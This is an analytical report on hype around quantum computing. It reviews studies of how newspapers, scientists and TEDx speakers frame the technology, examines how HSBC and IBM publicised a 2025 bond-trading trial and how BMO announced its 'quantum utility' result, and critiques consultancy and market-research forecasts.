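*Setting the Quantum Agenda* (2024), by Pöhlmann, Ma and colleagues at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, used software to analyse far more text. It covered 2,331 articles published between 2000 and 2023 in eight English-language newspapers from the United States, Britain, China and India. The software grouped the sentences into 54 topics, which the researchers sorted into six narratives. A second program scored the 20 most typical sentences in each topic for positive, neutral and negative tone, with the three scores adding up to 1.

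The coverage was mostly neutral, with an average score of 0.6 for neutral tone. Commercialisation was the most positive narrative, scoring 0.41 for positive tone and 0.05 for negative. Indian and Chinese newspapers were more positive than British and American ones. Pöhlmann and colleagues link this to differences in press freedom.

Tone is a poor guide to exaggeration. An accurate report that engineers had halved an error rate would score as positive, a baseless warning that criminals will empty bank accounts next year as negative, and a false forecast in flat business prose as neutral. The scores also reflect other subjects, because the software analysed whole articles that mentioned quantum technology. The commercialisation narrative, for example, includes topics on self-driving cars, chatbots and the Chinese company Alibaba.

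*Narratives on quantum technologies* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to other kinds of text. It compared 36 government documents, 163 business reports and 2,023 newspaper articles by the share of sentences on each of five themes, but did not measure tone.

| Theme | Newspapers | Business reports | Government documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical aspects and applications | 28.3% | 66.6% | 37.8% |
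| National technology strategies | 23.8% | 1.5% | 39.6% |
| Politics and global conflict | 19.5% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| People and society | 15.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Business and market development | 12.5% | 22.2% | 13.1% |

Newspapers covered a wide range of themes and gave growing space to the rivalry between the United States and China. Governments favoured what Suter and colleagues call "quantum sovereignty", the idea that a country needs its own quantum industry for its economy and security. Business reports concentrated on what the technology might do and how companies might profit. One recurring business narrative, "Getting Quantum Ready", admits that the technology is immature but urges firms to act now so that they are not caught off guard. This may be good advice about replacing encryption but poor advice about a use for which nobody has a worthwhile speedup, and counting themes does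 not show which kind of advice a report gives.

The St. Gallen data give only weak support to the group's conclusion that public discussion of quantum technology is fairly restrained, because the theme "technical aspects and applications" covers both correct explanations of a qubit and predictions of industrial upheaval. Suter and colleagues illustrate this theme with a 2020 business report predicting that quantum devices would "profoundly impact and disrupt" defence, transport and other markets.

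The business sample is also limited. It comes from the 15 largest consultancies and from articles in a Swiss library database, so it is weak evidence about hardware makers or start-ups. *An integrated view of Quantum Technology?*, an earlier version of the comparison by Suter, Ma and colleagues, quotes both the consultancy Accenture and a journal article on drug discovery as business sources. Some of the technical content in the "business" column may therefore be researchers' own writing. The two versions also give different numbers of newspaper articles, 2,331 and 2,023, but the same number of newspaper sentences, so at least one of these counts is probably wrong.

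### What scientists promise in their papers

Physicists were predicting uses for quantum computers long before consultancies became interested. Karami and Cramer looked for such predictions in 168 papers, roughly the ten most cited for each year from 2007 to 2023. They chose papers whose abstracts combined a term such as "quantum computing" with a word such as "application" or "use". Half of the papers were reviews, which summarise a field and leave more room for speculation than reports of single experiments do.

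Karami and Cramer found 152 passages that mentioned a possible use of quantum computers. Of these, 86 were vague, and the most common vague promise was that quantum computers would be faster at certain tasks. Another 53 were somewhat more specific, naming a field such as quantum chemistry, and only 13 described a definite use. Karami and Cramer did not try to judge which promises were exaggerated. A vague promise can be accurate, and "faster at certain tasks" is a fair description of what quantum algorithms offer.

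The wording did change in some papers by scientists further from quantum research. In 2008 a group of Austrian and American scientists wrote in a physics journal that quantum computers promised to solve "certain computational tasks much more efficiently" than classical ones. A 2023 article on healthcare technology, whose corresponding authors worked on computer systems and machine learning, said that quantum computing "helps in making critical decisions significantly quicker". This claim is not limited to certain tasks and is in the present tense, although no quantum computer was speeding up medical decisions in 2023. Another group, mostly computer scientists, wrote in 2022 that quantum computing might have "a revolutionary effect on AI", although no general speedup for machine learning on ordinary data was known.

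Chemists, whose subject is closer to quantum physics, tended to discuss how to develop a useful quantum computer as well as what it might do for them. Karami and Cramer suggest that chemists do this because they know more about the field. Physicists sometimes made forecasts that readers could check. One review reported that researchers expected a quantum computer to outperform a conventional one "perhaps as early as 2017". Google announced such a result in 2019, so the forecast, which was openly uncertain, was only two years off.

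These examples show that scientists outside quantum research make promises about it, but not how often. Karami and Cramer judged how far an author was from quantum research by the journal the paper appeared in, which is a rough guide. Their search also favoured papers that advertise applications, and they say they cannot tell whether promises have become more common. They found a clearer imbalance between technologies, with 164 passages about quantum computing and 29 about quantum sensing, which uses quantum effects to make precise measurements, although sensing is closer to practical use. Quantum computing may appeal partly because its uses are uncertain, so scientists in many fields can imagine it solving their own problems.

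Some physicists say that they or their colleagues hype on purpose. Participants in Soto-Sanfiel, Chong and Latorre's focus groups described overselling in grant applications and giving in to press offices. Karami and Cramer cite later work by Soto-Sanfiel and colleagues as evidence that scientists take an active part in hype and see it as a way to advance their careers. This is the best evidence of motive in any part of the chain, but it is testimony from a small group in one country, and much of it is about other people. The researchers did not compare it with the participants' papers or proposals.

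By contrast, Wang and Xu found no exaggeration by the scientists quoted in their 192 news stories. Both findings can be true, because a physicist may oversell a project to a funder and then describe it soberly to a reporter. Reporters often quote scientists to explain a point and leave the dramatic language for the headline. Wang and Xu also excluded newswire press releases, where exaggeration by researchers or universities would be easier to find.

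### Are experts more careful than non-experts?

The only large comparison of experts and non-experts uses TEDx talks, which are short, locally organised public lectures posted online. In 2023 Meinsma and other colleagues coded 501 talks on quantum science or technology, using most of the same frames as the later newspaper study. The newspaper study compares the two sets of results.

| What the coders found | TEDx talks | Dutch newspaper articles |
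|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 34% | 33.2% |
| Risks | 5% | 5.5% |
| Quantum physics as "spooky" or mysterious | 23% | 24.2% |
| Economic development or competition | 5% | 8.6% |
| Solving social problems | 7% | 3.4% |
| A quantum concept explained, where quantum technology came up | 54% | 50.6% |

The figures for stage speakers and newspaper journalists are surprisingly similar. The largest difference was in mystical claims, such as that quantum physics shows everything in the universe to be connected, which appeared in 73 talks but only ten newspaper articles. Editors may therefore filter out some kinds of nonsense that a speaker can say unchallenged.

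According to Löffler and colleagues, who summarise the TEDx study, non-experts explained the underlying concepts less than experts did. This matters because an audience that has heard nothing about interference is more likely to believe that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. They also report that only 4% of the speakers gave a balanced view of benefits and risks. This is weaker evidence of exaggeration than it may seem, because only 34% mentioned benefits and 5% mentioned risks, so about two-thirds of the talks probably mentioned neither. Many of the speakers were explaining physics, not discussing a technology.

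The definition of an expert is a bigger problem. The TEDx coders counted as experts both scientists and leaders of organisations, including start-ups, working in quantum science or neighbouring fields. A chief executive with a quantum computer to sell could therefore be in the same group as a university physicist. The comparison shows something about who explains the physics, but not whether people who sell quantum computers describe them less accurately than people who study them.

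Löffler and colleagues interviewed twelve non-experts and marked 87 passages as nuanced, meaning that the speaker gave a balanced account. They marked 12 passages as hype, in seven of the interviews, and eight as alarmism, in five. They had expected a good deal of hype. Six of the twelve people also expressed outright scepticism. One journalist imagined that quantum computers might make the trains run on time and end hunger, but did not see "anything of this sort happening".

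The setting probably accounts for much of this, as Löffler and colleagues note. They asked people to speak as they would to a colleague, in private conversations of about 55 minutes. Interviewees had time to reconsider what they said, whereas a speaker on a stage has a few minutes to hold an audience. The researchers also found their interviewees largely through their own contacts and the Dutch quantum network, and people who agree to talk about a technology for an hour are likely to have thought about it. Since the study included no experts, it cannot show that non-experts are more careful than physicists.

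People can also sound balanced and be wrong. All twelve interviewees gave at least one vague use for quantum technology, and 56% of the uses they named were vague, almost the same share as in the scientific papers. They gave specific uses more often than the papers did (26% against 9%), but a specific use can still be wrong. One was a blood test with instant results. Both start-up employees in the sample thought a quantum internet would be much faster than today's, but its main expected benefit is security. Remarks like these look like honest mistakes by people working in the industry.

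### Where does the exaggeration start?

The evidence suggests that scientists made many of the original promises, though not necessarily the worst exaggerations. The claim that quantum computers would be much better at certain tasks was already in the physics literature by 2008, while the St. Gallen group's business and government documents date mostly from 2015 or later. But people in the field tended to qualify their promises, and in the few cases that can be compared, people further away dropped the qualifications when they repeated the claim.

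Journalists do not seem to be the main source of exaggeration. Most of their dramatic wording appears in a minority of stories, but most of them leave out doubts, which makes other people's promises sound more certain than they were. News sites also publish articles by people with something to sell. Wang and Xu's sample includes a *Forbes* piece by the chief executive of a quantum software company about twelve industries that quantum computing will affect.

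Companies are the hardest to judge because, although the physicists in the focus groups blamed them, none of these studies counted the claims in their press releases, investor presentations or product pages. The most direct account comes from a start-up employee interviewed by Löffler and colleagues, who said that researchers in the employee's own group had had to retract papers, and that the need to show investors some value pushed people to present results "too early before they are true". The employee compared the business to a flea circus, where the audience applauds and throws money although nobody has seen the flea jump. This is one disillusioned employee's opinion, and there is no count of company claims to check it against.

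None of the studies covers what corporate innovation teams tell their managers, or what investors tell each other in newsletters and online forums. The news samples end in 2021 or 2023, before the quantum announcements of 2026. The studies also didn't test whether readers believed the coverage, so its effect on the public is largely unknown.

Quantum research money also funded some of the studies of exaggeration. The Dutch national quantum programme supported both the newspaper study and Karami and Cramer's study, and Wang and Xu had a university award for quantum approaches to global threats. There is no sign that the funding affected their results, and all three teams published findings that are awkward for the field.

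The most useful missing study would take individual results in quantum computing and check which of the conditions their discoverers attached still appear in the press release, the company announcement, the consultancy report and the newspaper article. Karami and Cramer cite two studies, from 2014 and 2019, that traced hype into the media, but neither they nor the other researchers have yet done the same for claims about quantum computing.

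## How did a bank's trial become a quantum trading headline?

On 25 September 2025 HSBC announced that IBM's quantum computers had helped it improve its predictions of which bond quotes clients would accept by "up to 34%". The scientific paper, both companies' announcements and a later note by HSBC's own analysts are all public, so the claim can be traced. HSBC (2025) put "world's first-known quantum-enabled algorithmic trading" in its headline. *Enhanced fill probability estimates in institutional algorithmic bond trading* (Ciceri, Cottrell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on past records that involved no actual trades. The improvement disappeared when an ordinary computer simulated the same quantum calculation without errors.

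### What the bank wanted to predict

Big investors often buy and sell corporate bonds through dealers such as HSBC instead of on an exchange. A client asks several dealers for a price, and each replies without seeing the others' quotes. The client then accepts one quote or lets the request expire. A dealer therefore wants to know the fill probability, the chance that the client will accept a given quote.

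Suppose a dealer can quote a price that would earn €1,000 and has a 40% chance of acceptance, or a more competitive price that would earn €700 and has a 60% chance. The first earns €400 on average and the second €420, so the second is slightly better. But if the second price's real chance of acceptance is only 50%, it earns €350 on average and the dealer has made the wrong choice.

HSBC supplied records of its automated replies to 1,073,926 requests, mostly for European corporate bonds, from September 2023 to October 2024. The researchers focused on the last 69 trading days, which had 143,912 usable requests, and drew a random sample of 16,000. Clients had accepted about 37% of the quotes. For each request, 216 numbers described the bond, the request and the market at that moment. The 34% figure comes from this sample, which is about 1.5% of the full record.

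The quantum computer transformed the 216 numbers, and standard machine-learning models then made the predictions. Ciceri and colleagues used the numbers to set the strength of operations on neighbouring pairs in a chain of 109 qubits, then measured each qubit in three ways, averaging over 4,096 runs. This gave 327 new numbers per request. They trained four common types of model (logistic regression, gradient boosting, a random forest and a neural network) on the new numbers and tested them on later requests. For the classical baseline, they trained the same four models on the original 216 numbers.

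The quantum step cannot add information about the market, as Ciceri and colleagues acknowledge. At best, it could rearrange the information the bank already had into a form easier for the models to learn from.

### Where the 34% came from

Ciceri and colleagues scored each model by its AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen accepted quote a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

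| Input to the models | Test within a day of training | Test one trading day later |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | About 0.63 | About 0.63 |
| Quantum circuit, simulated without noise | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shorter quantum circuit on IBM's hardware | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Longer quantum circuit on IBM's hardware | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The 34% is the gap between 0.63 and 0.97 for the four models together. The gap was larger for the neural network, at 39 points, and smaller a day later, at 24 points.

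The paper's abstract calls the 34% improvement a "relative gain", which is misleading. The score rose from 0.63 to 0.97, a gain of 34 percentage points but a relative gain of 54%. A relative gain of 34% would have produced a score of about 0.84. A reader named Gavin raised the difference between the two measures in the comments on a blog post about the trial, and suspected the researchers of choosing the one that gave the bigger number, but they had chosen the smaller one. The models also covered 92% of the distance between 0.63 and a perfect score. All three percentages describe the same result, so a customer or investor can learn very little from a percentage without the two scores behind it.

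None of them means that HSBC would win 34% more trades or earn 34% more. An AUC measures only how well a model ranks accepted quotes above rejected ones. A model that gave every accepted quote a 51% chance and every rejected quote a 49% chance would have a perfect AUC, but a dealer who used those percentages to choose between the €1,000 and €700 quotes would often choose badly. Another commenter, Casira, argued that traders care most about quotes with a 25% to 75% chance of acceptance, and that in that range the model using quantum data gave worse estimates than the ordinary one.

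### Why the simulation matters

Errors in quantum hardware are known as noise. If the quantum calculation had helped the models, a simulation without noise should have helped at least as much. Instead, the simulation did slightly worse than the bank's original data, and the longer circuit, which had more time to pick up noise, did best. Ciceri and colleagues wrote that the size of the gain "seems questionable and cannot be explained in detail".

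One of their follow-up checks makes the quantum calculation look even less important. They replaced the operations on pairs of qubits with pauses of the same length, reran the circuit on the hardware and got comparable scores. Those operations make a quantum computer hard to simulate. Without them, each qubit evolves separately, apart from stray interactions, and an ordinary computer can describe 109 separate qubits with 218 amplitudes instead of 2¹⁰⁹.

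A score of 0.97 is also suspiciously high. Whether a client accepts HSBC's quote depends partly on rival dealers' offers, which HSBC cannot see, so no computer should be able to make nearly perfect predictions from HSBC's data.

A likelier explanation is leakage, which happens when test data accidentally contain clues to the answer. The noise in a quantum processor changes slowly over time. If, hypothetically, the machine had processed most of the accepted quotes in the morning and most of the rejected ones in the afternoon, each group would contain a faint trace of the noise at that time of day. A model could then learn to recognise the trace instead of patterns in the market. Ciceri and colleagues said they could not exclude such time-dependent traces. When they fed the hardware the same input 16,000 times, the typical measurement shifted by only about 0.0014 between the first and last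 third of the run, but a model that combines 327 measurements can detect a shift too small to see in any one of them.

Two other IBM machines gave scores within about 1% of the original. This makes a fault in one processor unlikely, but it would not rule out leakage if the requests went through in the same order each time.

The researchers also tried to break any link between the noise and the outcomes. They trained the models on the 16,000 sampled requests and tested them on other requests from the same 69 days, none of which had been run through the quantum computer. They gave each new request the quantum computer's output for a very similar request in the sample. The best average score fell to 0.89, still far above 0.63.

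This is the strongest evidence in HSBC's favour, but the check has a weakness. It assumes that the outcome of one request reveals nothing about the outcome of a near-identical one, whereas models can predict from market data only because similar requests tend to end the same way. So if leakage had marked a sampled request as accepted, a near-identical request could have received the same mark and often had the same outcome. Running the requests through the hardware in a new random order would have been a more direct test, but outsiders would need HSBC's trading records to do it.

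### From the paper to the announcements

HSBC repeated the paper's 34% figure in its announcement, as did IBM in a shorter one. Six weeks later, HSBC's investment research arm repeated it in a note, *Quantum Revisited* (2025).

| Document | Description of the result | Account of the noise-free simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ciceri and colleagues | "relative gain of up to ∼ 34%" in test scores, of unknown cause | It did no better than the original data |
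| HSBC, announcement | "up to a 34 percent improvement" over common classical techniques | None |
| IBM, announcement | "up to a 34% improvement over purely classical techniques" | The results were "not reproducible on classical computers simulating quantum computers" |
| HSBC, research note | "a remarkable 34% boost" | None |

The number reached the headlines almost unchanged, but without the paper's caveats. The paper warned that the pattern in its scores was not evidence that the models had found real signals in the quantum data, yet HSBC announced that IBM's processor had helped "to better unravel hidden pricing signals in noisy market data". The paper also did not guarantee that the result would hold for other data or market conditions, but Philip Intallura, HSBC's head of quantum technologies, called the trial "a tangible example" of how quantum computers "could solve a real-world business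 problem at scale" and predicted that the competitive edge would grow.

Intallura, who made the boldest public statement about the research, is one of the paper's sixteen authors, all of whom work for HSBC or IBM. The claim grew through someone who had access to every caveat, rather than through outsiders who misunderstood the research. The announcement kept some hedges, such as "up to", "could" and "potential value", but a reader would have had to open the paper to learn why they were there.

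IBM's sentence about the simulation is literally true, but it gives the opposite impression from the paper. Specialists would understand that a gain that a noise-free simulation cannot reproduce probably did not come from the quantum calculation, but other readers would take "not reproducible on classical computers" to mean that the quantum computer did something classical computers cannot. The next sentence begins with "Still", so IBM may have meant this one as a caveat.

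Business and financial news outlets then repeated the "34% better" claim but left out the problem with the simulation, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. IBM's shares rose that day, though the news may not have been the cause.

The research note went further than the announcement by dropping "up to". It also used the trial as evidence that quantum computers were moving from laboratories to commercial use. HSBC's analysts were citing their own bank's publicity to investors, more than six weeks after Aaronson's criticism became public. HSBC says its research staff work independently of its investment bankers, and there is no sign that anyone told them to mention the trial. But repeating a disputed figure without mentioning the dispute is hype, as it is with Google's 10,000 years. The note ends with a standard warning that HSBC has not independently verified its sources, even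 though the trial was its own.

### Aaronson's critique

In *HSBC unleashes yet another “qombie”*, Aaronson called the bank's claim a "qombie", his word for a zombie claim of quantum advantage that keeps coming back with no truth behind it. He argued that a gain that depends on noise is "a strange artifact" of the methods the researchers happened to compare. In his view, a team should first show a real quantum advantage on some problem, even a useless one, and only then look for a practical benefit from that same advantage. He thought HSBC's trial was meant to generate headlines.

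Aaronson says he has no investments in quantum computing, partly to protect his independence. But sceptics can also make money from their views. He offered to speak for $50,000 on a conference call that the former drug company executive Martin Shkreli was organising to push back on quantum hype, and said he would give half the fee to good causes.

He also asked how many similar comparisons had gone badly and never been published. Suppose researchers test 20 useless methods and call any of them a success if luck would produce a result that good only 5% of the time. Each method has a 95% chance of failing, so if the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. That leaves about a 64% chance that at least one looks good, and a paper that described only that one would look convincing. The researchers could bring the chance of any false success back to about 5% by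 requiring a result that luck would produce only 0.25% of the time.

HSBC and IBM tried more circuits than they reported in detail. The paper gives results for two, but according to its list of contributions, members of the team evaluated "a variety of quantum circuits". That is normal in research, but readers need to know how many there were. Luck alone is still a poor explanation for the result, because the classical scores typically varied by about 0.04 and the gain was more than eight times that. Trying many set-ups could have caused a different problem, because one with leakage would score best and researchers would then choose to pursue it. Aaronson's question about unpublished failures matters more for trials that report gains of a few per cent.

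In the discussion below his post, Aaronson gave four conditions that he would like any story told to quantum investors to meet:

1. The hardware exists, or somebody could plausibly build it.
2. It runs a quantum algorithm that somebody has actually discovered.
3. The algorithm gives a real speedup over the best known classical methods.
4. The problem matters to the company, its customers or its clients.

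The HSBC trial meets the first and fourth conditions, since IBM's machines exist and a better estimate of fill probability would be valuable to a dealer. It meets the second only weakly. The circuit came from a physical model of magnetism, with market data in place of the magnet's properties, and the researchers gave no theoretical reason why it should help with bonds. The trial fails the third condition because it compared the accuracy of predictions, not the number of steps needed to make them. The quadratic speedup known for Monte Carlo pricing does not apply to this task.

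### Does a useful result need a speedup?

Several readers objected that Aaronson had set the wrong test. Dikshant Dulal argued that usefulness does not have to come from a speedup, and that noise can sometimes help a quantum model train. Another reader pointed out that neural networks are extremely useful although nobody adopted them for a theoretical speedup.

They are right in principle that a bank would be sensible to use a noisy processor that reliably improved its predictions, even before anyone understood why. Aaronson's third condition is a good test of claims about quantum advantage, but it is too strict for deciding whether a product is worth buying.

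Aaronson replied that if the benefit came from noise, a systematic search would have found it just as easily in "chicken entrails or sunspots". A buyer of a noisy quantum processor therefore needs to know whether a cheaper source of randomness would work as well. Ciceri and colleagues added artificial noise to their simulations and could not reproduce the gain. This weakens Aaronson's suggestion that any noise would have worked, but it fits leakage well, because simulated noise would not include a real machine's drift. If leakage is the explanation, the gain would disappear as soon as the bank tried to price live trades.

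Yotam Vaknin raised a more technical objection about the simulator. He noted that classical computers normally can't simulate more than 100 qubits exactly, so the researchers used a method that can leave out small contributions to save memory. If it left out something important, the simulated circuit might have failed for that reason rather than because the quantum calculation was useless. Vaknin still doubted that the trial showed any quantum advantage.

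The circuit was an easy case for this method, though the point is fair in general. The simulator stores the qubits as a chain, and the memory it needs depends on how closely the two sides of each link are connected. One round of operations on neighbouring qubits can multiply the number of values needed at a link by at most four. According to the settings in the paper, the longer circuit had four rounds, so no link needed more than 4⁴ = 256. A laptop can store the whole chain, about 14 million numbers, without leaving anything out. The noise-free simulation should therefore have been almost exact, and its failure to help counts strongly against the quantum calculation.

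Dennis, another commenter, defended the comparison with noise-free simulation by saying that nobody can realistically simulate the noise of 109 qubits. This may be true of the full circuit, but it is less persuasive for the version in which the researchers replaced the operations on pairs of qubits with pauses, since most of what remained was the noise of individual qubits. Aaronson reported that similar defences had arrived under several names with identical phrasing, and he treated them as an organised campaign.

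A reader called Llor made the best case for the researchers, arguing that the paper never claimed a quantum advantage. Aaronson largely agreed. He said he would have had no objection to a paper that reported that noise seemed to improve some predictions and asked for help explaining it, but that HSBC and IBM had run a marketing campaign that gave people a different impression. The difference between the paper and the announcements supports him, since the paper openly states doubts about its results and provides much of the case against the announcements.

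Casira also gave a commercial reason for doubt. A dealer with a real edge in pricing usually keeps it secret, so publishing suggested that HSBC valued the marketing more than the method. This is only circumstantial, since banks also publish research to attract staff and partners, but a bank that could predict its clients' decisions with a score of 0.97 would have had a strong incentive to say nothing.

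### BMO's "quantum utility"

Fourteen months later another bank, Canada's BMO (2026), announced on 19 November that it had "demonstrated quantum utility in a machine learning application" using IBM's machines. EconoTimes' *BMO Reports Quantum Method Used Fewer Samples in Feature Selection* (2026) describes the bank's work with Democritus University of Thrace in Greece on feature selection, which means choosing the columns of a dataset that will help a model most and dropping those that repeat information in other columns. BMO said its method needed 10 to 100 times fewer samples than traditional techniques to get similar results.

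BMO defined "utility" as work that a quantum computer can do reliably at a scale beyond the practical reach of exact classical computing, although the word suggests that the method is useful. Approximate classical methods are often good enough, and they soon caught up with IBM's 127-qubit experiment of 2023, which IBM had also presented as evidence of utility. In an interview reported in PYMNTS's *BMO to Deploy Quantum Computing Technology by Year’s End*, BMO's head of AI and quantum, Kristin Milchanowski, instead used the word to mean the point at which a quantum computer gives useful results for some problems. Neither meaning requires the quantum computer to outperform a bank's existing software.

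Using fewer samples may not save time either. If "samples" means rows of customer data, needing 100 times fewer could help a bank with little data. If it means candidate answers generated by the computer, slow quantum steps could cancel the saving, just as they can with a quadratic speedup. A machine that needs 100 times fewer candidates but spends 1,000 times longer on each one takes ten times as long. The announcement gave no sample counts, and EconoTimes reported that it also omitted the dataset, detailed scores and exact comparison method, and linked to no technical paper.

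By Aaronson's conditions, BMO has real hardware, a named method (Proxy Quantum Games) and a problem that matters to banks, feature selection, but it has not shown a speedup over the best classical methods. Outsiders also cannot check for the problems in HSBC's trial, because they lack BMO's baseline scores, the number of methods it tried and the result of a classical simulation. IBM's quantum researchers reviewed the work, but IBM sells the machines. HSBC's announcement was more boastful, but it came with a paper that let critics find the weaknesses within days. When IBM claimed quantum advantage in July 2026, it invited outsiders to test its claims against the best available classical methods. BMO could have done the same with a public dataset.

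BMO was careful in other respects. It described client modelling and risk detection as possible future uses and reported no use in its daily operations, and Milchanowski stressed that the work was at an early stage. PYMNTS's headline the same day, *BMO Says Quantum Computing Can Help Banks Detect Risk* (2026), presented a possible future use as a present ability, while EconoTimes kept to what the bank had reported.

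In December Milchanowski made the more modest case that marginal improvements in sequencing payments, managing cash and forecasting could be valuable, according to PYMNTS's *Why Quantum Computing Only Needs to Make Payments 1% Smarter* (2026). At the scale of a large bank that is surely true, but a 1% improvement from better ordinary software would be just as valuable and may cost less. Small gains are also the hardest to distinguish from luck. If test scores vary by 0.04, as the classical ones did in HSBC's trial, a bank would need to average about a hundred independent tests before a gain of 0.01 stood out clearly, and it would have to account for every method it had tried.

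## What do consultancies and market researchers sell?

Consultancies soon began citing HSBC's bond trial. McKinsey's annual *Quantum Technology Monitor* (2026) lists it on a slide about banking as an "example impact" of quantum computing. A 2026 BCG article includes it among examples of companies' growing experimentation. Neither the slide nor the article mentions that a noise-free simulation failed to reproduce the trial's gain.

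Both firms advise companies for a fee, so they gain when executives decide that quantum computing needs attention now. Market researchers, conference organisers and trade news sites have a similar interest. These interests do not make their figures wrong, and some of their forecasts have been good.

### The products and who pays for them

Market researchers sell forecasts of an industry's sales. MarketsandMarkets' *Quantum Computing Market* starts at $4,950 for a single reader and forecasts a market of $20.2 billion in 2030. Grand View Research's *Quantum Computing Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis Report* starts at the same price and forecasts $4.24 billion. LP Information's *Global Quantum Computing Market Growth (Status and Outlook) 2024-2030* (2024) costs $3,660. According to its listing, the report "requires updating with new data", which the publisher does within 48 hours of an order.

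Consultancies give away many of their forecasts because these bring in clients for other work. McKinsey's customer survey found that companies spent 19% of their quantum budgets on consultation. Much of that work is advice on preparing for quantum computing. In 2021 BCG told companies to begin with an "impact of quantum (IQ) assessment", which matches a company's problems to quantum algorithms. In 2026 it recommended a "center of excellence" and early partnerships with vendors. Vendors also run adoption programmes, and an analyst at the research firm Forrester, quoted in BigDATAwire (2025), advised companies to explore them "to stay competitive".

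Conferences bring sellers and potential buyers together. *The quantum hype cycle, revisited* (Harris, 2022) describes one that The Economist held in London, where a managing director at Bank of America said quantum computing would be "bigger than fire". On the same stage, IBM's Jay Gambetta set out limited year-by-year engineering targets.

Some trade news sites also sell advice and marketing to the industry they cover. The Quantum Insider's *Global Quantum Computing Market to Double by 2028, Reaching $3 Billion* (2026) is an announcement by QED-C, an association of quantum companies. The site published it under QED-C's name and headline and added an "Insider Brief" at the top. The forecast is fairly cautious, but the page is not independent reporting.

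### How McKinsey reached $2.7 trillion

McKinsey's best-known figure is its "value at stake", an estimate of the economic benefit that quantum computing might bring to its users. The 2026 estimate is $1.3 trillion to $2.7 trillion by 2035. For each industry, McKinsey multiplied forecast yearly sales or spending in 2035 by the percentage that quantum computing might add or save, then added up the results. The percentages came largely from interviews with experts, and McKinsey does not say how many it interviewed.

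| Part of the estimate | Yearly total in 2035 | Assumed effect | Value at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug companies' research and development | $690 billion spent | 5–20% saved | $35–140 billion |
| New kinds of business for drug companies | $3,100 billion in sales | 0.5–5% added | $15–150 billion |
| Cheaper substitutes for existing chemicals | $9,035 billion in sales | 1–1.5% added | $90–135 billion |
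| Improved chemical products | The same sales | 1–1.5% added | $90–135 billion |
| Newly invented molecules | The same sales | 1–1.5% added | $90–135 billion |
| Chemical companies' research and development | $271 billion spent | 20–50% saved | $55–135 billion |

Most of the estimated value comes from taking small percentages of very large totals. McKinsey uses the same guess of 1–1.5% for all three kinds of extra chemical sales, which together make up more than half of its $450–800 billion estimate for chemicals. The sales total also includes sales by makers of rubber and plastic products. If each guess were 0.1%, the three would be worth $27 billion instead of at least $270 billion, and readers have no obvious way to tell which is nearer the truth.

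The total depends on several assumptions, some of which McKinsey states in footnotes:

- Quantum computers will be good enough by 2035, and enough companies will use them, to change the totals for whole industries.
- McKinsey compares the savings with today's methods and not with whatever ordinary computers can do in 2035.
- Some of the benefit overlaps with that of generative AI, so the two cannot simply be added together.
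- Extra sales count the same as savings, although a company has to spend money to make and sell more products.

The comparison with today's methods matters most. Suppose drug companies' research costs 20% less in 2035 than it does now, but AI and better ordinary software would have saved 15% anyway. Quantum computing would have contributed the other 5%, or about $35 billion instead of $140 billion.

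Finance and transport account for $600 billion to $1.1 trillion of the total. McKinsey attributes these benefits to better portfolio choices, faster Monte Carlo simulation, fraud detection, routing and scheduling. For most of these uses, the best known speedup is at most quadratic, which is unlikely to make up for the slowness of quantum operations. No general speedup is known for fraud detection. Part of the value in payments comes from "quantum money", a theoretical form of cash that nobody could copy. It would need quantum hardware that banks do not have.

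McKinsey labels the estimates "approximate and not definitive projections of business value". McKinsey (2026), the web page that introduces the report, is less cautious. Its opening says innovative companies "can no longer afford to wait and see". Much further down, it says the return on investment in the near to medium term "remains difficult to quantify" and that most applications are still experimental or hybrid. An executive who reads only the opening would miss these caveats.

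### What BCG changed and what it kept

BCG (2021) forecast that quantum computing would create $450–850 billion of value over the next 15 to 30 years. About 80% would go to users, such as drug companies and banks, and 20% to vendors. It also said that $5–10 billion could start to reach users and vendors within three to five years, if the technology grew as fast as the main vendors promised.

Three years later, Bobier, Langione and colleagues (2024) reported for BCG that quantum computers offered "no tangible advantage" over classical ones in business or science. They cut the near-term estimate to $100–500 million a year, 1–10% of the earlier one. They blamed hardware errors, a shortage of new algorithms and unexpectedly strong competition from classical computing, especially AI.

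In 2024 BCG left its long-run estimate of $450–850 billion unchanged and brought part of it forward. In 2021 it had expected vendors' sales to reach $90–170 billion a year only once machines achieved "full-scale fault tolerance", meaning that they could correct their own errors at large scale. The 2024 article expects the same sales by 2040, yet puts full-scale fault tolerance after 2040. In the press release, BCG (2024) reaffirmed the long-run figure in the second paragraph and admitted in the fifth that its near-term assumptions had been "overly optimistic".

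BCG's 2026 article says that quantum computing can create up to $3.5 trillion "at maturity", then gives a long-term estimate of $450–850 billion without explaining how the two figures are related. McKinsey's estimate for the chemical industry alone is about as large as BCG's smaller total. Because the estimates differ this much, both between the two firms and within BCG's article, they are better read as illustrations than as measurements.

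In the same article, BCG warns that by the early 2030s quantum hardware could be the most powerful specialised computer in the world "with few practical uses", because too few algorithms solve real problems. BCG sees this as a reason for companies to get involved sooner and help find uses, though it could equally be a reason to wait until somebody finds one.

### How much do quantum companies actually sell?

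Users' benefits are hard to measure, but sales should be easier. Even so, estimates for 2025 vary enormously, partly because firms count different things.

| Source | Figure for 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| S&P Global (2026) | About $160 million | Revenue of the listed companies IonQ, D-Wave and Rigetti, worked back from forecasts for 2026 |
| BCG | About $550 million | Spending by companies, universities and governments |
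| McKinsey | $1.1–1.4 billion | Revenue of quantum computing companies |
| QED-C | $1.4 billion | Quantum computing market |
| MarketsandMarkets | $3.5 billion | Quantum computing market |
| McKinsey | About $15 billion | Revenue, investment and large technology companies' own spending |

A large part of McKinsey's revenue figure is an estimate for private start-ups, which do not publish accounts. IBM is not among the three listed companies in the first row. S&P Global (2025) reported that IBM had booked $1 billion of quantum business, but bookings are orders, which can take years to become revenue. In 2024 BCG's Matt Langione said vendors' revenue was approaching $1 billion a year. BCG later estimated $550 million for 2025, which is hard to reconcile with his statement unless the firm changed what it counts.

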